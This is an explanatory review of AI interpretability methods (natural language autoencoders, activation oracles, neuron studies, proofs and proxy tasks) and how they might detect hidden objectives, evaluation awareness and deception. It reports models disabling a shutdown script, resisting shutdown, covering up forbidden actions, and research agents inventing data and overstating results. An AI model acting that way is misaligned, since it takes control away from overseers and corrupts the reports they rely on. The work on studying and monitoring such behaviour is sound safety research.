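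The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text is true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the start of a document and lists what a language model would need to track to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the lists. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from this starting point.

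The first round explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65%, though for a different model and without rescaling the activations. The K-means experiment showed that a good reconstruction doesn't prove the description is right.

### Do the texts become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they knew what information the activation should contain, such as the occupation of a user who had only hinted at it. Training improved scores on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, for example, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

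A language model would do well on these tasks just by reading the input, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that anyone needs one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes harder tests that use information a chat model probably hasn't learned to state. One uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages and checks whether the NLA can reveal the writer's native language.

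The two models could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. To check, the researchers shuffled the passages, paraphrased them or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction became only a little worse, so the visible meaning seems to carry most of the information. Summarizing the text in two or three sentences made reconstruction much worse, but a summary also removes ordinary information.

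### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, and in one conversation it switched to Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the NLA texts referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the texts mentioned the language the model would switch to well before the switch, and hardly ever mentioned others. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated some prompts in the training data into English but not their answers, and they then found such data. A search of feature labels would probably have missed this, because nobody had a reason to search for the user's supposed native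 language.

In another case, the auditors gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, built from dictionary features, supported this account. The texts mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers thought it had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

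The reconstructor also makes it possible to steer with words. A researcher edits the text, rebuilds an activation from both versions, and adds the difference Δ to the original activation:

$$\Delta = \hat{h}(z_{\mathrm{edited}}) - \hat{h}(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". When the change was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

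A second experiment is better evidence, because the edited word had no direct connection to the output. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. A steering vector made by changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text led to more odd answers than a random vector did. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

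### Signs that the model recognises a test

Anthropic's dictionary study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already linked evaluation awareness to better behaviour in tests. Researchers can use NLAs to look for this awareness in answers that never mention a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it in 16% of cases in a destructive coding test, though Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested there. It also reports signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

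These percentages depend on an arbitrary counting rule. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the whole answer if the NLA text for any one of them showed awareness. If such signs appeared independently on a share *p* of tokens, the share of answers counted would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

A result of 26% therefore needs signs on only 0.6% of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing conditions, and most of the comparisons come out as expected. Measured awareness rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts these comparisons as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, which is a weaker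 claim than that the model believes it is in a test.

The method also missed awareness that the model stated openly. In a test where the model can blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 mentioned suspecting a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a long answer, which could explain some of the misses, but the NLA texts for tokens right next to these remarks also showed no sign of awareness.

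### The hidden objective, without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in reward models. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it found that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The researchers had trained the NLA and a comparison SAE only on generic text. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

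A win rate of 15% is still low. If runs were independent, an auditor would need 19 for a 95% chance of at least one win, and would then have to recognise which of the 19 reports was right. Earlier work also helped the researchers choose a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for the biases. The output of NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general idea, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to prefer.

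Text search worked better when the right data was available. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often looked up "reward model" and found the planted documents almost immediately. Giving them an NLA as well did not help. This supports the suspicion that data access explained much of the original teams' success. The NLA is more useful when the revealing documents are missing or too rare to find.

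### Invented detail

NLA texts often contain false statements about the input. For the carrot couplet, one text quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, another named a historical source that the passage never mentions. This also happens with models other than Claude. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites tests on Qwen3.6-27B in which almost every NLA text contained a claim that the context contradicted.

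The training reward helps to explain this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that the reward favours any text the reconstructor can use to lower the error. A false detail on the right subject may help, since the name of the wrong Korean king still points to Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this when they deleted single claims. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction most, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims, and more training didn't make false claims rarer.

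The verbalizer's claims about the general theme are more often true than the names and quotations it gives, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. However, the researchers could check these rules of thumb only for claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text. There is no such check for a claim that the model suspects a test or wants to mislead a grader. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might also infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

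### Asking an activation a question

An NLA text may not mention what the researcher wants to know. LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a decoder model to answer specific questions using a target model's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another language model writes the training questions and answers, along with matching "control prompts" that give the target an attribute, such as a goal or persona. The researchers record the target's activations on each control prompt, and the decoder learns to produce the right answer from those activations and the question. For example, a control prompt might tell the target to discuss paradoxes in quantum mechanics, and the decoder has to describe how the assistant engages the user.

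*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to a wider range of training tasks, in the hope of getting a model that can answer any question about an activation. The oracles could answer questions quite different from those in training. They could also report information that fine-tuning had put into a model, although they had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

Much of the training needs no human labels. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that reads activations from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B. The oracle's training mix of 288,000 examples was 37.5% questions about the user, 37.5% predicting text around the activation, 20% predicting the model's answers and 5% predicting the next step of the model's written reasoning.

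The wording of a question can influence the answer, so researchers sometimes ask it in more than one way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and compares the logits of the two words. If "evaluation" leads by 1.5 in the first order and trails by 0.5 in the second, its average lead is 0.5, much smaller than in the first order alone.

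Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned Opus 4.6 verbalizers into oracles by training them on Pan and colleagues' questions. All of these did better than an oracle that started from the ordinary model, so learning to write NLA texts evidently taught some general skill in reading activations. But a first stage that needs less compute, in which the model learns to reproduce the tokens just before the activation, often worked about as well. Simple rewordings changed scores by up to ten percentage points.

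A direct question also gives the oracle something to guess from. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may plausibly guess "yes", whereas an NLA that mentions Russian gets no such hint. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes earlier findings that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and that about half of their free-text answers on safety tasks are too generic to check. One remedy is to draw several answers and keep only those that mostly agree. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries another, in which one model turns the activation into text without seeing the question and a second model answers from that text alone.

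A negative answer is no more reliable, because a concept can be present in an activation without appearing in the oracle's answer, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) also questions where correct answers come from, and asks whether they contain anything that the input text wouldn't already reveal.

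### Goodfire's case for neurons

NLAs and oracles add another large model that researchers have to trust. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues for using no second model. The essay revisits the best-known example of polysemanticity, a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), his new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

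The old image model that contained this neuron had hardly any readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames its architecture. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with later improvements to the architecture, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He thinks that most neurons with apparently unrelated meanings started with one meaning and then extended to related ones. For instance, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

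For language models, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Modern neurons have two because they multiply two numbers, a gate *g* and an input *u*, each computed from the layer's activation:

$$a = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}} \times u$$

The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector to the residual stream. With *g* = 3 and *u* = 2, *a* is 5.7. With *g* = 3 and *u* = −2, *a* is −5.7, so the neuron adds the opposite vector. If both numbers are negative, *a* is positive again, but with *g* = −3 and *u* = −2 it is only 0.28. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found in *GLUScope* that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions, so one description per neuron may not be enough.

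Cammarata acknowledges that his 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations he includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), provides more precise evidence. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few small MLPs called experts. Goodfire has also put an atlas of neurons online.

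Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero at every token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. So most of what these neurons do seems to depend on their strongest activations.

The researchers then grouped each neuron's activations by their role in the model's computation, and found that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role. Finally, agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways.

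In the detection test, a judge used a description to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This test has the same weakness as detection scores for SAE labels, because random text contains few near misses. Rare firings are less of a problem, though. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 3% of texts, and the judge misses 5% of those and wrongly picks 5% of the rest. The neuron will then fire strongly in 37% of the texts the judge picks, compared with 0.2% for the SAE feature that fires in one of 10,000 contexts.

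The simulation test measures whether a description is good enough to stand in for the neuron. The researchers ablate the neuron, replace its strong activations with values predicted from the description, and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

$$R = \frac{L_{\mathrm{ablated}} - L_{\mathrm{simulated}}}{L_{\mathrm{ablated}} - L_{\mathrm{ceiling}}}$$

The ceiling is the most damage that the procedure could repair. Suppose ablation raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and the best possible repair would lower it to 2.02. A description that lowers it to 2.042 has repaired 73% of the repairable damage, the figure that Tigges and colleagues report. This test is more demanding than picking out texts because it weights errors by their effect on the model. It doesn't cover the weaker activations.

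In a third test, texts written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard to do with a label that only summarised a few top examples.

### Support and objections

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" to the output in response to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label doesn't mention "John". They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

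*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour.

Tigges and colleagues' ablation result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models. At each layer, the original test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but it also left intact an extra expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18%.

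The number of neurons a model needs on each token also grows with its size. At the same 2.9% rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even a neuron with one clear meaning may be one of a few hundred thousand that matter on a given token.

Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, which may already be similar. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens by K-means instead of by the router's choices, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

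The results could also change with the text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, calls for the same tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The objection is serious because BERT's neurons had a clear meaning within each collection of text, but that meaning changed from one collection to the next. It matters most for safety, where the aim is to anticipate behaviour on unusual inputs, because a description that works on ordinary text may be little help in predicting that behaviour.

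Established researchers had mixed reactions to Cammarata's essay, which came before the November results. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

### How much is left to read

The table compares the approaches for models of about 27 billion parameters, assuming one minute to inspect each feature or neuron. An NLA text can be up to about 500 tokens long, which takes roughly a minute and a half to read.

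| Approach | Whole model | One token |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary (Qwen-Scope) | 5.2 million features, 44 person-years | 3,200 features, 53 hours |
| Neurons (Gemma 3 27B) | 1.3 million neurons, 11 person-years | 286,000 neurons, 4,800 hours |
| NLA | No list | One text per layer, 1.5 minutes |
| Activation oracle | No list | One short answer per question |

The list of neurons is shorter than the list of features only if each neuron needs just one description. With a separate description for each of the four sign combinations, the list grows to 5.3 million and takes as long to read as the feature dictionary. On a single token, far more neurons than features are active, so researchers would have to rank the neurons by attribution before reading their descriptions. The comparison slightly favors features, because 3,200 features leave part of the activation unexplained.

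With NLAs, the computer does most of the work that the reader would otherwise do. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at one layer would mean generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 16 graphics processors a day and a half. SAEs and simple classifiers need much less computation to run on every token. This matters for monitoring activations directly, which *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) now lists among Anthropic's priorities.

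Counting is also harder without a fixed dictionary. A feature has the same index in every conversation, so a researcher can measure how often it fires, compare two models or set an alarm. An NLA may describe the same state in different words each time, so someone has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Language models can search and cluster the texts, but using them brings back the errors of automatic labelling. If a text doesn't mention deception, the activation may contain none, or the verbalizer may have omitted it or been unable to express it. An NLA also can't show which part of an activation led to a claim, or how the model computed that activation.

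Neurons have the advantages of a fixed list without some of the dictionary's problems. They don't depend on the random seed of a second network, and none is missing. A fine-tuned model has the same neurons in the same places as the original, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each one with its counterpart. But listing every neuron doesn't capture every concept. The list leaves out what attention does, and changing a single fact usually means changing many neurons, so a researcher may still have to work out which ones belong together.

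## What would count as understanding the model?

Researchers who can't read every feature, neuron or description disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Some still want a complete list of the model's parts. Others would accept answers to particular questions, AI systems that do the reading, formal arguments that nobody has to read, or any method that helps with a safety problem. These goals differ most clearly when applied to the same question, such as whether a model contains a feature for deceiving its users.

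### A complete list

In 2022, before anyone had trained a large dictionary, *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed the most ambitious use for one, known as enumerative safety. If researchers could list every feature of a model, they could check that none of them stands for deliberate deception or manipulation. Cunningham and colleagues called this an ambitious dream and hoped that their early SAEs were a step towards it. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers are still working on taking models apart completely.

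A complete list of features is attractive because it would include dangers nobody has thought of. As testingthewaters recalls, the field's original motivation was partly that people kept discovering new capabilities in language models, some of them harmful, years after training. Tests on prompts can miss such a capability if none of the prompts triggers it, whereas a complete list would include even a feature that fires only on a secret password.

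Existing lists are far from complete, but even a perfect one would be hard to use this way. A model that can follow a crime novel needs to represent lying, so a capable model will almost certainly have features for deception. Templeton and colleagues found some in Claude 3 Sonnet and cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The labels given to features may also be wrong. According to *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might fire on any vaguely religious text.

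A list of parts also doesn't show how the parts work together. Suppose a model has one feature for what the user believes, another for the belief being false and a third that promotes agreement. A reader of the list would find nothing to object to, since a good tutor needs the first two to correct a mistake and agreement is often just politeness. But if they were connected in the wrong way, they could let the model knowingly leave the user with a false belief. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a full list would be a significant step towards showing that certain circuits, or groups of interacting features, don't exist.

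That further step is enormous, because the 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary form 72 trillion pairs. Reading them at a minute each would take 600 million person-years. The two features in most pairs hardly affect each other, so a program could discard nearly all the pairs. But a harmful circuit might contain fifty features instead of two, and someone would still have to recognise it.

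Studying neurons would remove one of these obstacles, because a model's neurons are already listed. If Cammarata is right that most of them are readable, the remaining problem is mostly to work out how they interact. He wants researchers to study this by having agents run very large numbers of experiments.

### Answers on demand

People rarely understand a large system by knowing all of it. Software companies run programs with millions of lines of code that no employee has read in full, and when something breaks, an engineer looks for the lines responsible. Researchers who build activation oracles hope to examine models in much the same way, getting an answer to any question about a model without reading all of it.

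This fits the way many investigations begin. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's investigations of model misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of the context drove its decision. The investigators already have a conversation and a question, so they can ignore almost everything else in the model. They can also check their answer by changing the context and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. testingthewaters suggests that, at a minimum, such answers should let us predict the model's behaviour better than we could from the prompt alone.

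The weakness is that somebody has to think to ask the question. Anthropic's researchers learned that Claude Opus 4.6 was guessing users' native languages when it answered an English question in Russian. If the guess had only made its answers slightly less helpful, they would probably never have looked.

Suppose a model deceives users in one conversation in a million and leaves no visible sign. Investigators who examine 1,000 suspicious-looking conversations a day would do no better than if they picked conversations at random. On average, they would take 1,000 days to reach the first deceptive one, and they would still have to ask the right question about it.

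Open-ended questions reduce the problem. A researcher can ask what changed between two models, or use a natural language autoencoder to describe an activation without first naming a concept to look for. But someone still has to choose the conversations and notice the sentence that matters. Reassuring answers about a thousand conversations also don't amount to a statement about the whole model, which enumerative safety was supposed to provide.

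### Letting AI systems do the reading

AI systems could also inspect the features and notice patterns, while people check samples and summaries. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 and presented the work as part of a plan to automate alignment research. Agents can now design and run experiments as well as write labels.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes an early test of this with 2025 models. Goodfire gave its agent a bacterial genome and a dictionary for Evo 2, a model of DNA, and asked it to "find interesting SAE features". One feature the agent found fires on genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Human researchers had already found and published the same feature.

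Broad knowledge is an advantage here. A machine-learning specialist might see nothing special in Evo 2 behaving differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, but an agent that knows biology would recognise them as the three signals that end a protein. Several agents can also work on one question independently, and agreement between them is some evidence that the result is real.

However, research has no equivalent of the automatic tests that show whether a program works, and Goodfire found that its agents were too optimistic. They sometimes invented data they couldn't get. One described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", and others treated 100% accuracy as a breakthrough when it was probably due to a bug. Goodfire expected better models to make fewer of these mistakes, and in the meantime used a second agent to criticise the first. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment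 code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Human checking then became the bottleneck, because agents produced results faster than people could review them.

To rely on the final report, people have to trust that the agents understood the features, reported them honestly and kept the important findings in their summaries. Losses add up over successive summaries, as they do over the steps of triage. A finding with a 90% chance of surviving each of four rounds has only a 66% chance of reaching a person. Reading a random sample of the agents' original reports would reveal general carelessness, but would almost certainly miss a single false report about a dangerous feature.

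A better check is to secretly plant some harmful features and count how many the agents report. This is a good test of competence but a weaker test of honesty, because current models often recognise tests, and a dishonest model could report the planted features while leaving out others.

People could instead use an older model that they have more reason to trust. tsogt argues in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026) that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. The argument relies on the hypothesis that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If this is true, delegation would be considerably safer. But a stronger model may have concepts that the weaker one lacks, and the weaker model would be most likely to misdescribe those.

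### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, is looking for explanations that people don't need to read. Each would be a formal object that a program uses to calculate something about the model, such as how often it will do something catastrophic. Such an explanation could be as long and unreadable as the model. Its quality would depend on the calculation, so nobody would have to judge whether a label sounds right.

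The strictest test of understanding is a mathematical proof. Running a small model on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but this takes no understanding and quickly becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. Someone who knows how the model works should be able to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list.

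A simplified model with invented values shows how such a proof works. Its input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The model gives each number an attention score and attends to it in proportion to *e* raised to that score.

1. Check that each number's score is at least 5 higher than that of the number below it. The largest number in any list then gets at least this share of the attention:

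$$w \ge \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-5}} \approx 0.98$$

2. Check that if the model attended only to the largest number, that number's logit would be at least 10 higher than any other.
3. Check that attending to any other number can favour a wrong answer by at most 20.
4. Combine the results. The correct answer always wins by at least 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, so the model is right on every list.

The proof uses 64 scores and 4,096 logits instead of 16.8 million runs. It is short because it relies on a correct account of the mechanism, in which the model attends to the largest number and copies it.

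Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee therefore measure understanding without depending on anyone's opinion.

Real weights also contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. If 1,000 terms are each off by 0.01 in one direction or the other, the proof must cover a total error of 10, even though the total will typically be only about 0.3 if the errors are independent. This gap grows over many layers, and nobody has a useful proof of this kind for a large language model.

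Heuristic explanations, the Alignment Research Center's main proposal, rely on estimates that stand until someone finds a reason to revise them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the principle in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). An estimator treats two quantities as unrelated by default and revises its estimate when an argument shows that they are connected. Suppose a model deceives a user only when two internal conditions hold together, and one holds in 0.1% of conversations and the other in 0.01%. Without an argument connecting them, the estimator multiplies the two rates and predicts that both conditions hold in one conversation in 10 million.

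| Basis for the estimate | How often both hold |
|---|---|
| Proof from the two rates alone | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Presumption of independence | 1 in 10 million |
| The same, after learning that B holds in 2% of conversations where A does | 1 in 50,000 |

A test of 10,000 random conversations would probably contain no such case, even at the higher of the two heuristic estimates. The explanation can therefore give a useful estimate for behaviour that nobody has observed.

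The default could be wrong in just the cases that matter. Training, or an attacker who plants a backdoor, could link A and B in a way that the explanation leaves out, and in this example the estimate would then be 200 times too low. The calculation also needs a formal definition of deception, which nobody has. One way to avoid defining deception is to explain why the model behaves as it does on ordinary inputs and raise an alarm when it produces an answer for a different reason. However, harmless new situations could also set off the alarm.

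### Judging methods by whether they help

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in December 2025 it announced that complete reverse engineering was no longer its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal. For example, a team that wants to detect hidden objectives in future models could practise on a model with a planted one, as the teams in Anthropic's auditing game did.

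Their main argument is that researchers otherwise fool themselves too easily. The team had measured progress by how accurately dictionaries rebuilt activations with few active features. It improved on that measure but learned little about whether the dictionaries were useful, because nobody knew what a smaller error would make possible. Proxy tasks gave clearer results. The team had predicted that classifiers built from SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar text, and this was mostly false. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda draws the same distinction as Peng and colleagues between discovering unknown concepts, where SAEs do well, and detecting known ones.

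Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend trying the simplest methods first. They give the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, and they didn't need to examine any features to find this out. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown despite this instruction, so confusion may not fully explain every model's behaviour.

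The team suspects that models have some clear structure behind their most important behaviour and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have hardly begun to explain. It is willing to work with the clear part, but it doesn't claim that full understanding is impossible. Nanda describes reverse-engineering a model so completely that one can be sure it contains no deception as a narrow aim. Earlier in 2025, Robert Wiblin had introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

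Critics accept the need for evidence but worry about which research the tasks will favor. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work survives if it beats simple baselines, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post made a related point about basic science, asking others to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their work would change the world. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. They suggest that after about two weeks, these researchers should either look for a task that confirms their insight or consciously decide to continue.

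*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the new direction but argues that researchers have no reliable way to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal. This seems the most serious objection for safety. Nanda and colleagues themselves describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model thinking "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. They recommend checking for such failures regularly, but that depends on somebody thinking of the right failure to look for.

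### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic, where the idea of enumerative safety began, made a similar change a year later. In the priorities update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by dividing them into readable parts and explaining how the parts interact. Full understanding has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

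The team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction instead of mainly through small components. Methods that translate activations into text are proving more tractable than a full account of the model, and Anthropic already uses them in monitors for its production systems. The team doesn't yet consider these methods reliable enough to be the main defence.

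Lindsey gives reasons from recent models. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies need to find out why and explain it publicly. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's.

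This is an important difference from DeepMind's position. The Gemini shutdown case was easy because the model's confusion was obvious from what it wrote. If future models write down less of their reasoning, the simplest method, reading what they write, will fail more often, and examining their internals will be worth more effort. The two teams also work differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's team tends to explore a behaviour freely until it understands what is happening, and uses measurable tasks mostly as a final check.

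### Does this model contain a feature for deceiving its users?

Suppose a shop uses a chat model to answer its customers. A dictionary for the model has a feature labelled "deception", which fires on crime novels and fraudulent emails. It also fires in one of 50,000 customer chats, when the model tells someone that a refund is impossible. The shop's policy, which is in the prompt, allows the refund.

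Someone compiling a complete list of features would say yes, but they would have said so from the crime novels alone. The list doesn't show whether the feature caused the false answer or merely fired because the conversation was about suspicious refunds. To find out, the researcher would need to know how the feature connects to the others.

An investigator working on demand would start from the refund chat. They could ask an oracle whether the model had registered the refund policy, then suppress the feature and see whether the answer changed. If the model had misread the policy, the false answer was a mistake. The investigation could settle this one case, but it would begin only if the customer complained or a monitor raised an alarm.

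Agents could examine every chat in which the feature fires, as well as thousands of features with less suggestive labels. The shop would have to trust them not to dismiss a single firing in 50,000 chats as noise. If they reported no problems, the shop couldn't tell from the report whether they had found none or left some out.

A formal explanation would first need a definition of the behaviour, such as the model stating something while its activations represent the opposite. A program could then estimate how often this happens, including in future customer chats. But to use this definition, researchers would need a reliable way to read what the activations represent, which is the problem they started with.

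A pragmatic researcher would turn the question into the task of catching false statements about refunds. They could collect chats in which the model's answer contradicts the policy, including some where it had misread the policy, and use them to compare the feature with a simple classifier and with a second model that only reads the conversation. If the second model caught the most false answers, they would use it instead of the feature. The shop would have a better monitor, but it still wouldn't know whether its model had meant to deceive anyone.
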